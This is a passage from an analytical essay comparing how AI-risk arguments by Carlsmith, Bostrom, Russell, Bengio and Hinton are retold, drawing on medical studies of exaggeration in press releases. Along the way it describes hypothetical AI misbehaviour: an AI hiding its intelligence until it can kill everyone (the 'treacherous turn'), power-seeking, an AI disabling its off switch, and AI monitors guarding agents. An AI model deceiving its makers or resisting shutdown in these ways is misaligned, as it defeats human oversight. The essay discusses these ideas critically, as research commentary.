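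Readers can also update the total themselves. AI companies now sell agents that plan and act, and compete to make them more capable. A reader who thinks this settles the first two premises can multiply the other four probabilities, 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, and get 9.9 percent. This nearly doubles the estimate without changing any of the probabilities about safety that Carlsmith chose in 2021.

### What did the students hear?

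In March 2022 Carlsmith presented the argument in a lecture series run by Harvard Effective Altruism, and later posted it as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. He kept all six premises, explained that each was conditional on the earlier ones, and gave the same probabilities and total. He mostly skipped the first and last premises, but he told the audience he was doing so and where they could read more.

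Carlsmith also left one of the report's weaker arguments out of his lecture. In the report, he called the chimpanzee comparison that Bostrom used at TED "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, he wrote, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. They also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of how they build AI. In the lecture he mentioned chimpanzees only to show that a species can become dominant without any one member taking over. Leaving out both the argument and the doubts about it did less harm than keeping the argument without the doubts, as Bostrom had done.

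The lecture leaves out two general cautions from his report, both reasons to distrust the total. He wrote there that specific visions of the future like this one generally turn out wrong, and that his friends and colleagues were mostly people already worried about AI. He did tell the students to take the numbers "with a grain of salt", and he repeated his worry about the number of premises.

Carlsmith discussed how unstable his estimate was only during the questions, much as Russell's five-year-old in the car came up only after his TED talk. Asked how firm the estimate was, Carlsmith answered, "I swing pretty wildly here", and said he could reach 40 percent or higher. He also said he was disturbed by how much the reviewers of his report disagreed. Some put the chance of doom by 2070 at 70 or 80 percent, and others put it very low.

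Another questioner asked where the numbers came from. Carlsmith had surveyed himself repeatedly over several weeks and looked at the medians. He had also used imaginary bets, asking himself whether he would rather win $10,000 if a premise was true or if he drew a red ball from an urn where 70 percent of the balls were red. Someone who prefers the urn must think the premise less than 70 percent likely. This method measures what a person believes, but it can't show whether the belief is correct.

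By the time of the lecture, the six numbers were out of date. Carlsmith told the students that his total had risen to "something above 10%", mainly because he was now more worried about premises two to five, but that he hadn't settled on new estimates. Two months later he added a note to the report with the higher total. Raising each of those four probabilities by only 18 percent of its value, for example from 40 percent to 47, would bring the total to about 10 percent. But a student who multiplied the numbers in the lecture would still have got 5 percent, and couldn't have calculated Carlsmith's new total from them.

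### The argument in three paragraphs

Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection. In that version, each premise is still conditional on the earlier ones, according to a footnote in Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Thorstad removed the conditions when he restated the argument. He could still assess whether each premise is true, but anyone who wants to multiply the probabilities has to put the conditions back.

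When Carlsmith announced the shorter version on the Effective Altruism Forum, he quoted three paragraphs from its conclusion as "an even shorter version".

| Premise | Report, 2021 | Three-paragraph version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | 65% | "more likely than not" |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | "I expect" |
| 3. Hard to make safe | 40% | "quite plausible" |
| 4. Used anyway, with terrible results | 65% | "plausible" |
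| 5. Attempts to correct it fail | 40% | "plausible" |
| 6. An existential catastrophe | 95% | Not stated as a step |
| Total | About 5%, later above 10% | "greater than 10%" |

The short version keeps the argument's steps in order, but its wording is too vague for a reader to reproduce the total probability. "Plausible" replaces both 65 percent and 40 percent. Suppose a reader takes "more likely than not" as 60 percent and "I expect" as 80 percent. The total is then 1.3 percent if each of the three "plausible" steps is 30 percent likely, and 16.5 percent if each is 70 percent likely.

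Carlsmith had warned the students that phrases like "significant risk" mean very different things to different people, which was why he used numbers despite their faults. In the three paragraphs he gave a number for the total but not for the steps, which leaves the steps open to that ambiguity. The report had called its estimate "highly-unstable", but here he wrote "I think" before the total, so a reader learns that the figure is his opinion but not how much it could change.

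The report ends by calling the risk "disturbingly substantive", and the three paragraphs call it "disturbingly high". His estimate had at least doubled in the meantime, so the stronger adjective reflects a change in his view rather than exaggeration.

### A safer path?

For his TED talk, Bengio could draw on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he and his colleagues had published two months earlier. They appealed to precaution rather than calculating the risk from a chain of premises. They argued that the possible harm from powerful AI agents is bad enough to justify looking for an alternative before anyone knows how likely that harm is.

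Bengio and his colleagues' alternative to agents is a "Scientist AI". An agent pursues goals by acting in the world, whereas a Scientist AI would develop theories that explain data and use them to answer questions, explicitly estimating how uncertain each answer is. They proposed using it to speed up science, check the actions of AI agents, and help researchers build even more intelligent systems safely. To check an agent, it would estimate the probability that an action would cause harm, and the agent could proceed only if that probability was low enough. The design therefore requires probabilities, although the argument for it doesn't depend on one.

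The plan works only if the Scientist AI has no goals of its own, which isn't guaranteed. A system trained to make accurate forecasts might learn to make its forecasts come true. If it predicted a run on a bank, for example, depositors might hear of the prediction and withdraw their money. Bengio and his colleagues suggested training the system on an objective that doesn't depend on its effects on the world. They also suggested asking it only hypothetical questions, such as what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer, so that it could gain nothing by influencing people. They claimed only that such methods would "reduce the risk of agency emerging".

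In the TED talk (*Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, 2025), Bengio began with his son Patrick learning to read from lettered blocks. Later he compared the Scientist AI to a selfless scientist who only wants to understand the world, and said it could serve as a guardrail against untrustworthy agents. He kept the basic idea and two of the three uses. He didn't explain how designers would stop the system from developing goals, or say that their methods might fail. A listener could easily think a Scientist AI would be harmless by definition, although keeping it harmless is one of the hardest parts of the project.

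The titles also became more confident. The paper's subtitle is a question, "Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" Bengio's TED talk was titled "The Catastrophic Risks of AI — and a Safer Path", and another talk from the same month is called *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025). Event organisers often choose talk titles, so these are poor evidence of what Bengio believed. He opened that other talk more cautiously, saying there "maybe is a path" to building safe agents.

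Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which about a hundred experts wrote with advice from a panel nominated by some thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. Its first full edition, in January 2025, describes three views on whether people will lose control of AI in the next several years, and no single probability could represent all three. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and some consider it only modestly likely but serious enough to deserve attention.

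The wording is less memorable than a warning from one famous scientist, but it shows how much experts disagree, which Bengio's talk and Hinton's figure cannot. It doesn't show which group has the better argument. Bengio could take a side in his own paper and at TED because he didn't need a hundred people to agree on each sentence.

### Ten percent of what, and by when?

Hinton's public figure has stayed between 10 and 20 percent, although the period it covers has varied.

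| Date | Setting | Probability | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | After leaving Google | About 10% | Catastrophic consequences | – |
| December 2024 | BBC Radio 4 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
| September 2026 | BBC *Newsnight* | 10% is a reasonable guess | Human extinction | Possibly within ten years |
| October 2026 | The Guardian | 10–20% | Human extinction | The next few decades |

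The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported Hinton's 2024 figure of 10–20 percent as an increase. Yet when the interviewer asked Hinton whether his view had changed, his answer began, "Not really". The interviewer then asked whether the odds had gone up, and he said, "If anything." His figure was the same in May 2025, according to RNZ's *Geoffrey Hinton* page.

A percentage means little without the period it covers, and this applies to the expert survey Bostrom quoted at TED. If the risk is the same every year, a 10 percent chance over thirty years is about 0.35 percent a year, while the same chance over ten years is about 1.05 percent a year. At the higher rate, the total chance after thirty years would be 27 percent, well above the range Hinton gave in 2024.

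The *Newsnight* interview came closest to the higher rate. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked Hinton about Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that Hinton thought 10 percent was a reasonable estimate and 1 percent would be silly, though he said nobody really knows how to estimate the risk. He had once expected the danger in thirty to fifty years, then in ten to twenty, and now thought it might arrive in ten years or less.

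He may have meant only that a catastrophe could begin within ten years, not that the whole 10 percent risk fell within that period. A written argument would probably have made this clear. Headlines about the interview left out different parts of his answer. The Chinese one kept the 10 percent, while The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) asked in its headline whether AI could kill humans within a decade and gave no probability.

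It is also odd that the figure has changed so little. If the danger is decades closer than Hinton used to think, researchers have much less time to prevent it, so the probability should presumably have risen. Its stability suggests he uses "10 to 20 percent" mainly to mean "a serious risk".

Hinton confirmed this in October, after Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called AI doom predictions "hurtful" (Scribner 2026, *Enough predictions*) and said that Hinton's number came from neither science nor research. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted people to know that something extremely serious might really happen (凤凰网 2026, *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*). He added that nobody would get into a car with a 10 percent chance of overturning.

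The car is a good defence of the warning but not of the number, because a sensible passenger would also refuse at 5 percent or 20 percent. Huang was right that Hinton had not derived the number, since Hinton himself had said that nobody knows how. But this doesn't show that the number is too high, because an estimate without a method could just as easily be too low.

Carlsmith's probabilities are also personal judgements, so Huang could make the same complaint about them. But a critic can dispute one of Carlsmith's premises and calculate how much the total changes, whereas they can only dispute Hinton's figure as a whole. Retellings of Hinton's figure are also harder to check, because the only sources to compare them with are other interviews.

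Hinton gives his argument in words. In Ma's *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026), he says that an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even if nobody intends harm. This is instrumental convergence, and it supports Carlsmith's third and fourth premises. But it doesn't show how likely such an AI would be to defeat everyone who tried to stop it, and the argument can't produce a probability of extinction without that step.

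Coxon's resignation raises the possibility that public estimates are too low. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully for the press but express fear in private. If so, some of them hedge more in public than their beliefs justify, which is the opposite of what Russell did with his theorem.

Hinton's more recent warnings rely less on the number. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. In November he warned of an AI "Chernobyl" in an interview with Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. Carlsmith's report puts the cost of the real Chernobyl at about $770 billion, so an AI accident that expensive would fall slightly short of the damage his fourth premise requires. Carlsmith also used nuclear accidents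 to explain why AI could be worse, since contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't actively resist the cleanup.

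## Do authors retell their own work more faithfully than others do?

Authors don't seem to be reliably more faithful than other people, although there is little direct evidence. Other people made the crudest errors about Bostrom's and Russell's talks, but some also kept conditions, doubts and disagreements that the two men left out on stage. Researchers don't seem to have systematically counted such errors for AI risk. They have done so several times in medicine, where much of the exaggeration in health news was already in summaries that scientists had written or approved.

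### Two posts about one talk

In his post for the Future of Life Institute, Haas wrote that Bostrom "posits we will hit ASI by 2040 or 2050". He left out the 50 percent probability and changed the forecast in three other ways.

| What Bostrom told the TED audience | What Haas wrote |
|---|---|
| The date is for human-level machine intelligence | The date is for superintelligence |
| It is the median answer of the experts he surveyed | It is what Bostrom himself "posits" |
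| "Nobody really knows" when it will happen | Left out |

Attributing the forecast to Bostrom was perhaps the most unfair change, because he had written in his book that the experts were too confident. Haas mentioned that the dates came from "his polls of researchers", but most readers would still think the prediction was Bostrom's own.

Bostrom had made it easy to confuse human-level AI with superintelligence by saying on stage that AI would go from village idiot to genius in "a few moments". Anyone who took this literally would expect both to arrive in the same year. Haas quoted that passage accurately and at length, immediately after getting the forecast wrong. He also described the people in the survey more accurately than Bostrom, who called them "some of the world's leading A.I. experts", though only about one in six were.

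The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which Bostrom advised, posted about the talk on the day it went online. CSER correctly described the talk's subject as human-level AI and noted both his concern about a speedy transition and his "relatively positive outlook". The rest of the post was mostly long quotation, which prevented nearly every mistake, though CSER transcribed Bostrom's "what is dumb" as "what is done". CSER also avoided Haas's error because it didn't mention the survey.

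Journalists with no connection to Bostrom sometimes retold his work more faithfully than his allies did. In 2014, while he was promoting a book containing many of other people's forecasts, a Bloomberg article carried by Metro attributed those forecasts to the AI research community. It also joked that the expected date seems to move back a year every year. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile from November 2015, noted that Bostrom rarely makes concrete predictions.

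Other coverage was worse. In his review of *Superintelligence* for the journal Futures, Brundage wrote that "mischaracterizations" of Bostrom and his endorsers "abound in the media". He cited only two examples, both opinion pieces whose writers tried to refute the worry by pointing out how limited AI was at the time. One, in Business Insider, had a headline promising seven reasons why Elon Musk was wrong about killer robots. Bostrom had argued, Brundage explained, that making dangerous AI systems safe is hard enough to justify starting decades early, but such writers treated this as a claim that these systems were near. Brundage did not measure how common the mistake was.

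### How TED described the talks

On its page for Russell's talk, TED asks how people can use superintelligent AI while "preventing the catastrophe of robotic takeover", and refers to progress towards "all-knowing machines". Russell expected machines to read everything people have written and to make better decisions than people can, but the second of his three principles is that the robot "does not know" what people value, and the off-switch game depends on that ignorance. TED's next phrase, "robots with uncertainty", describes his idea much better.

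TED also wrote that Russell's AI would solve problems using "altruism and other human values", which makes it sound like a machine of good character. Russell had told the audience he did not mean values in that sense.

Still, TED's description of the talk leaves out Russell's own biggest overstatement, the phrase "provably beneficial". Someone who read only the description would have an exaggerated picture of the danger but would not be misled about what researchers had proved.

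TED's description of Bostrom's talk, which Amara reproduces, weakens one of his claims and strengthens another. TED says AI "could" be as smart as a human being within this century, which is a weaker claim than a 50 percent chance by 2040 or 2050. TED also says Bostrom predicts that AI "will overtake us", but he said only that this was likely.

### A long essay and a short talk

Tim Urban retold Bostrom's argument at much greater length in a two-part essay for his blog, Wait But Why (2015). He published the second part before Bostrom spoke at TED, so he was working from the book. Guan (2015) called the essay "a perfect primer for the layperson" in *Wait But Why*, a short notice on the Future of Life Institute's website.

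| Claim | Bostrom's book | Bostrom's talk | Urban's essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| When human-level AI arrives | Survey answers, to take "with some grains of salt" | 50% by 2040 or 2050, but "nobody really knows" | 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 |
| How fast takeoff is | Fast or moderate more likely than slow | "A few moments" | Bostrom thinks fast "most likely"; experts give 10% for two years, 75% for thirty |
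| Chance of disaster | Existential catastrophe, which includes extinction, is "a plausible default outcome" | No figure | Experts give 31% to bad or extremely bad outcomes |

Urban reported the survey's timing more faithfully than Bostrom's talk did. He gave all three medians and quoted the question, including the instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". He also counted Bostrom among the thinkers who believe that nobody has grounds to be certain about dates. But Urban made the same mistake as Bostrom about what the experts were forecasting. They were estimating when machines could do most human professions, which Urban equated with AI that matches people "across the board".

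He then estimated a date for superintelligence himself. From the experts' answers about takeoff, he guessed that the typical respondent would expect it about twenty years after human-level AI. He added 20 to 2040 and called the result, 2060, a ballpark figure. Later in the essay he wrote, "The median expert put that moment at 2060." No expert had been asked for that date, and Urban no longer described it as a rough estimate.

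The sum was also doubtful, because adding two medians usually gives too early a date when long delays are possible. Suppose human-level AI is equally likely to take 10, 25 or 60 years from 2015, and the step from there to superintelligence is equally likely to take 2, 20 or 60 years, however long the first step took. The medians, 25 and 20, add up to 45 years, which gives 2060. But the median of the nine possible totals is 62 years, which gives 2077.

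Urban wrongly wrote that Bostrom thought a fast takeoff, lasting days at most, was the most likely kind. Bostrom had not ranked it above a moderate one, which can last for years. But Urban also reported that the experts gave only a 10 percent chance to a transition within two years, so his readers had reason to question whether a fast takeoff was likely. The TED audience never heard about this disagreement.

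Urban gave a figure of 31 percent for disaster, which combines existential catastrophe with outcomes that are merely bad on balance. Bostrom gave no such figure in his talk. Urban also wrote that, if Bostrom and others are right, superintelligence is likely to lead either to human extinction or to a kind of immortality. Bostrom made a milder claim in his book, that an extreme outcome was somewhat more likely than a balanced one.

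Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016), a blog post recommending Urban's essay, made the claim stronger still, calling the most likely outcomes "startlingly binary: extinction or immortality". The experts had given a 30 percent probability to outcomes that were neutral or only bad on balance, but they were asked about human-level AI, and Urban suspected that the neutral share would be lower for superintelligence.

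Urban also kept several steps of the argument that Bostrom dropped on stage. His main story illustrates the treacherous turn. Turry, a machine whose goal is to write greeting notes, hides its intelligence from its makers until it can kill everyone. He explained how the first superintelligence might suppress all its rivals, and why designers who want a machine to follow human morality must first decide whose morality and from which century. He named people who rejected the whole idea, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus.

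But Urban was careless about other qualifications. He wrote that an AI's motivation is simply "whatever we programmed its motivation to be", whereas Bostrom had warned in 2012 that giving a superintelligent machine a chosen goal might not be easy. Urban also called Turry's story the exact kind of scenario that terrifies Bostrom, although Bostrom had offered his own stories only as illustrations.

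The comparison is unfair to Bostrom, because the second part of Urban's essay alone is several times as long as Bostrom's TED talk. Urban had room to report three survey medians, the survey question and the experts' view of takeoff without cutting anything else. Sam Harris's 2016 TED talk, which makes a similar case, would be a better comparison because it is closer in length to Bostrom's.

### When the reteller is more careful

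Rohin Shah, the researcher who criticised *Human Compatible* for relying on one picture of AI development, also summarised the book and the off-switch paper in a newsletter. In summarising the paper, he included the condition that Russell left out of his TED talk, that the person must be rational, and explained what changes if the person makes mistakes. He also mentioned that making a robot more uncertain makes it less able to help.

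Shah also considered what might happen if the game continued after one decision. The robot might prefer to disable its switch, do something harmless, and watch people until it understood why they had wanted to stop it.

Shah was also more careful than Russell about social media. Russell wrote in the book that the consequences of click-maximising algorithms "include the resurgence of fascism", while Shah wrote that the algorithms had "arguably" caused much damage. But Shah did repeat, without a hedge, Russell's claim that they push users towards more extreme views.

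Yet earlier in the same newsletter, Shah dropped the condition in a one-sentence summary of the off-switch game. He wrote that the game shows an AI will let people shut it off because it is uncertain about its reward. Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook follows the same pattern, with an unqualified sentence in the first chapter and a proof with its assumptions in the sixteenth. In both cases, the length of the passage seems to explain the missing condition better than who wrote it.

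Shah was not a typical reteller, because he worked at Russell's research centre and wrote for people who already knew the field. Brundage had similar advantages as a researcher reviewing *Superintelligence* for an academic journal. He quoted Bostrom's cautious summary of expert opinion, in which Bostrom wrote that human-level AI "may perhaps fairly soon thereafter result in superintelligence". Brundage's readers saw three hedges about a step that Bostrom described at TED as taking a few moments.

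### Where exaggeration enters in medicine

Medical researchers have studied a longer chain of retellings, from scientific paper to press release to news story. The largest early study was *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014). It compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the original papers and the 668 resulting news stories.

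They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: giving readers more direct advice than the paper did, presenting a correlation as a cause, and applying results from animals to people. They rated causal claims on a seven-level scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is low on the scale, "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" is higher, and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" is at the top. A release counted as exaggerated if its main claim rated higher than anything in the paper's abstract or discussion.

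Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) replicated the study under the same title, using 348 releases from the same universities in 2014 and 2015. This time two people coded every document independently. The last two columns of the table give the share of news stories that went beyond the paper.

| Exaggeration | Years | Releases that exaggerated | News after an accurate release | News after an exaggerated release |
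|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 17% | 58% |
| Causal claims | 2011 | 33% | 18% | 81% |
| Animal results applied to people | 2011 | 36% | 10% | 86% |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 60% | 49% |
| Causal claims | 2014–15 | 27% | 16% | 82% |
| Animal results applied to people | 2014–15 | 21% | 9% | 72% |

In 2011, universities presented correlations as causes in a third of their press releases. Journalists who received an accurate release did so in under a fifth of their stories. Multiplying these rates by the number of stories suggests that about seven in ten stories that exaggerated causation followed a release that also did. The comparison somewhat favors journalists, because the press office had already done the harder job of putting a technical paper into plain English.

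Sumner and colleagues concluded that most of the responsibility for press releases must lie with the scientific authors. They reported that scientists and press officers usually draft the releases together, and that universities do not issue them without the scientists' approval. In a preliminary survey, they found that a surprising number of scientists were willing to call their own releases exaggerated.

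The result for advice did not replicate. In the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* (2022), Petroc Sumner said that journalists and press officers consider it their duty to reinterpret findings for their audience. Bratton and colleagues gave the example of a study linking chocolate to a lower risk of disease. If a journalist advised readers not to eat too much chocolate, the coders would have counted this sensible caution as an exaggeration because the paper did not include it.

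Exaggeration can enter before the press release. In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) examined 70 clinical trials and their press releases for "spin", meaning reporting that emphasises a treatment's benefits more than the results justify, intentionally or not. A common example was failing to acknowledge that the main result was not statistically significant.

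They found spin in the conclusions of 40 percent of the abstracts, the short summaries that authors write of their own papers. The release contained spin in 93 percent of cases when the abstract did, and in 17 percent when it did not. They also found news coverage for 41 of the trials. The coverage contained spin in 21 cases, and in 16 of those the same spin was in both the abstract and the release.

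The abstract is the closest thing in these studies to an author's talk, since it is a very short version of a long work by the same people. Yavchitz and colleagues also examined quotations in press releases. Of the 58 releases that quoted the paper's authors or outside experts, 52 percent presented the results with emphasis, for instance as paving the way for further work, while 38 percent used moderate language, for instance by calling for further investigation.

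Assessors who read only the press releases judged 79 percent of the treatments beneficial, compared with 54 percent among assessors who read the full papers.

Even the full paper may overstate its findings. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that about 40 percent of 168 papers based on correlations already made causal claims. A press release that repeated such a claim would be faithful to its source and still wrong. The same problem arises with Russell's *Human Compatible*. A talk that repeated the first chapter's claim that uncertain machines "will necessarily defer to humans" could be marked "kept".

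### Do journalists make findings sound surer?

Much larger studies that used software to compare texts have made the answer less clear. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021), Pei and Jurgens matched 6,586 findings in paper abstracts with the same findings in news stories. On average, the journalists expressed less certainty than the scientists had.

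In *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022), Wright and colleagues used 1.1 million pairs of findings from whole papers and found the same when they compared news with abstracts. But when they compared news with the sections where scientists discuss their studies' limitations, it was the journalists who overstated. Scientists may simply write more boldly in abstracts than in limitations sections, so whether a news story looks cautious or reckless can depend on which part of the paper it is compared with.

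Comparisons with *Superintelligence* also need caution. Bostrom says in the preface that many of his points are probably wrong, but at the end he compares humanity to children playing with a bomb. A retelling that quotes the bomb comparison, as Urban's does, is faithful to the ending but bolder than the preface.

*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) reports that people generalised and sensationalised findings more often on Twitter than in science news, but added certainty about equally often in both. They added certainty and causal strength to computer science findings more often than to findings from biology, medicine or psychology, but generalised and sensationalised the computer science findings less. Several distortions often occurred together, as in Haas's sentence about Bostrom.

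### What if the press release is more careful?

Studies show that news stories tend to match press releases, but journalists could also be reacting to something in the original paper. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested whether changing a release changes the news in *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial with nine British press offices. They divided 312 press releases into four groups. For one group they suggested claims that matched the strength of the evidence, and for another they added a statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group received both changes, and in a control group they replaced only an irrelevant word.

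The press offices could refuse the suggestions, and many had already begun to write more cautiously on their own, so the groups were more alike than the researchers had planned. Headlines matched the evidence in 56 percent of news stories when the researchers had suggested better claims and 52 percent when they had not, a small but statistically significant difference. Journalists mentioned the limits of the evidence in 15 percent of stories when the researchers had suggested a statement and 10 percent when they had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

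The differences were much larger when Adams and colleagues sorted the releases by what they contained. Headlines matched the evidence in 60 percent of stories when the release matched it well, and in 32 percent when the release matched it poorly. Journalists passed on a statement about cause and effect in 20 percent of stories when the release included one, and almost never added one themselves. These figures are weaker evidence that the releases caused the differences, because press offices that accept caveats may differ in other ways from those that refuse them.

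Together, the results suggest that a careful source helps retellers be careful, but that they still drop most caveats. Four out of five stories left out a caveat that was in the release. Still, a journalist who has only the release can't pass on a caveat that isn't there. Someone who learned about the off-switch theorem only from the main part of Russell's talk was in the same position.

None of these studies directly tests authors who speak for themselves. A scientist and a press officer who wants coverage usually produce a press release together. Yavchitz and colleagues found spin about as often in releases by press officers (48 percent) as in those by others (47 percent), but the others were companies and institutions. Distance from the author may reduce exaggeration, though the evidence is weak. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* (Buhse, Rahn and colleagues, 2018) cites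 a study in which 23 percent of scientific journals' press releases exaggerated advice and 21 percent exaggerated causal claims. Both rates are lower than those for universities in 2011, and a journal has less reason than a university to promote a particular scientist. However, other differences between the samples could also explain the lower rates.

Medicine also has clearer rules about what counts as exaggeration. Researchers broadly agree that a correlation alone doesn't establish a cause, so a coder can check a sentence about wine and cancer without being an expert on either. It is harder to judge whether "a few moments" overstates the speed of takeoff, because that depends on what Bostrom meant by a joke.

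### Knowledge and motive

The best argument for letting authors popularise their own work is that they know what qualifications its claims need. Russell explained why the person's rationality matters when Chris Anderson asked him about the off switch, and Carlsmith told a student how widely his estimate of the risk varied. Haas could not have answered either question. But both authors gave these qualifications only because somebody asked, which people watching a recording can't do.

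Authors also know their own opinions best. Bostrom would never have told an audience that he predicted superintelligence by 2050, and he knew that he did not consider a fast takeoff more likely than a moderate one. He was much less reliable about other people's opinions, and Urban reported the survey more fully than Bostrom did on stage.

An author also has more to gain from persuading people. Brundage noted that Elon Musk had donated $10 million for AI safety research and that $1.5 million of it would go to a centre led by Bostrom. Bostrom ended his TED talk by urging people to do this kind of research. There is no sign that money affected what he said, and he was more cautious about several claims on stage than in the book. Other people have motives too, since TED wants viewers, bloggers want readers, and a columnist who sets out to refute Musk benefits if Musk's claims seem foolish.

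The more serious problem is that an author's mistakes are harder to catch. Anyone who doubts Haas's sentence can check it against Bostrom's talk in 16 and a half minutes. Checking the talk means consulting a book that takes more than 14 hours to read aloud, or a survey with its own definitions. Most people would also feel less need to check it, because they assume authors know what they wrote, so the author's mistakes pass to everyone who relies on the talk.

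Retellers, however, can be corrected by the people they write about. Urban's essay included a frightening account of "gray goo", tiny robots that copy themselves until they have consumed all life on Earth. After it appeared, Eric Drexler, who coined the term, emailed Urban to say that people love scare stories and that this one "belongs with the zombies". Urban added the reply to the essay. A researcher who presents their own argument in a recorded talk can't easily add a correction, and there is nobody with greater authority over the argument to send one.

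Bostrom's and Russell's own accounts are the best place to start for someone who wants to know what they believe. An informed reader such as Shah or Brundage may give a better sense than either man's talk of how strong the argument is and who disagrees with it. A short summary by an enthusiast who has only watched the talk is the least reliable of these sources.

### A study that could settle it

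The comparisons with Haas, TED, Urban and Shah cannot show whether authors or retellers are more accurate in general. The examples are few, some are well known because they contain a striking mistake, and they differ in length, audience and purpose. Even a consistent result from so few would be weak evidence. If authors and retellers were equally accurate, one side would still do better in at least five of six comparisons about 22 percent of the time, assuming no ties.

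A better study would take a set of papers and ask each paper's author and a professional science writer to prepare a ten-minute talk on the paper for the same general audience. Before seeing either script, two coders would list ten claims from the paper with their hedges and conditions. They would then record whether each script kept, dropped, strengthened or reframed each claim, and whether the script added anything.

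The coders must not know who wrote each script, so an editor would have to make "I argue" and "she argues" read alike. Bratton and colleagues (2020) similarly used software to remove every mention of the year from their documents, so that coders could not tell whether a release came out before or after the 2014 study.

How many papers this would take depends on how large the difference is. Suppose authors overstate 33 percent of their claims and other writers 18 percent, the rates at which universities and journalists introduced causal exaggeration in 2011. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of claims needed from each side is

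*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.33 × 0.67 + 0.18 × 0.82) ÷ (0.33 − 0.18)² ≈ 129

Claims in the same script are correlated, because a careful writer tends to be careful throughout. With ten claims per script and a correlation of 0.1, the number of claims needed rises by a factor of 1.9, to about 245 from each side, or 25 scripts. Sumner and colleagues took three to four hours to code each paper with its release and news, so two coders might finish in about 200 hours. If the true rates were 33 and 28 percent, the study would need about 250 scripts from each side, but a difference that small would hardly matter to an audience.

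The researchers could also play the talks to members of the public and ask them what each talk had established and how certain it was. Their answers would show whether a missing condition misleads people or whether they supply it themselves. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) tested patients and caregivers in a similar way, to see how spin changed their view of a treatment's benefits. Authors who know their scripts will be checked may take unusual care, so the researchers should also code talks that the same authors had already given.

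## Why do authors drop qualifications, and does keeping them cost trust?

Authors may drop qualifications because a claim sounds less important with its conditions attached. This is a more likely reason than lack of time or fear of losing the audience's trust. Bostrom had about a minute and a half left when he finished his TED talk. In an interview that ran for more than an hour, Russell explained why an uncertain machine lets people switch it off, but again didn't say that this depends on their judgement. Fear of losing trust would be a poor reason because experiments suggest that giving a range around a number barely reduces trust in the speaker.

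### Eighteen minutes and one idea

Chris Anderson set TED's limit at eighteen minutes because that is "long enough to be serious and short enough to hold people's attention". According to Fortune's *Why TED talks are better than the last speech you sat through* (2014), he also wanted speakers who usually go on for 45 minutes to think about what they really want to say, and he considered eighteen minutes the perfect length for a message to go viral. His guide to public speaking, published between Bostrom's talk and Russell's, tells speakers to cut their topics to a single big idea and connect every point to it, according to Fortune's *How to give a TED talk* (2016).

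The one-idea rule gives speakers more reason to cut some qualifications than others. Bostrom's main idea was that a superintelligence has to share people's values. The surveyed experts' doubts about a fast takeoff belong to a separate argument about how much time people will have, so a speaker following the rule might well cut them. But the rule gives no reason to cut the rationality condition from Russell's theorem, because the condition is part of the idea.

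TEDxBend's *Speaker Guide*, written for a local event that uses TED's format, gives more detailed advice. It tells speakers to explain their idea "clearly and with conviction" and to leave the audience feeling positive about the idea's chances of success. TED's own coaches may have told Bostrom and Russell something different. Bostrom's "fairly optimistic" would suit the guide's advice, as would his closing picture of people a million years from now looking back gratefully at this century.

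But the guide also tells speakers to discuss legitimate counter-arguments and "reasons you might be wrong". It advises them to cut everything they can "without losing the integrity of your argument", even things they consider important. A speaker who followed all this advice would drop many details but keep the qualifications a claim needs to be true.

Bostrom also had time for about 227 more words at the speed he was speaking, because his recording is 89 seconds shorter than the limit. He could have added both a sentence on how long takeoff might last and the book's definition of the treacherous turn, and still finished more than a minute early. Speakers sensibly leave some margin, but probably not 89 seconds.

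Russell's long interview is stronger evidence that the time limit doesn't explain the omission. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he repeated the off-switch argument without putting any condition on people's judgement. Later he explained at length that people are short-sighted, weak-willed and emotional, but he presented this as a difficulty for machines that learn from human behaviour, as he had at TED. The condition is also missing from his slides for other specialists (Russell, 2019).

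### Who are the books for?

Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* for "an earlier time-slice of myself", which he warned in the preface "could prove a narrow demographic". The blogger Chace, who hoped the book would find a huge audience, quotes this passage in his review. He thought Bostrom's search for precision often led to an overly academic style, with unexplained words such as "percept" and "irenic".

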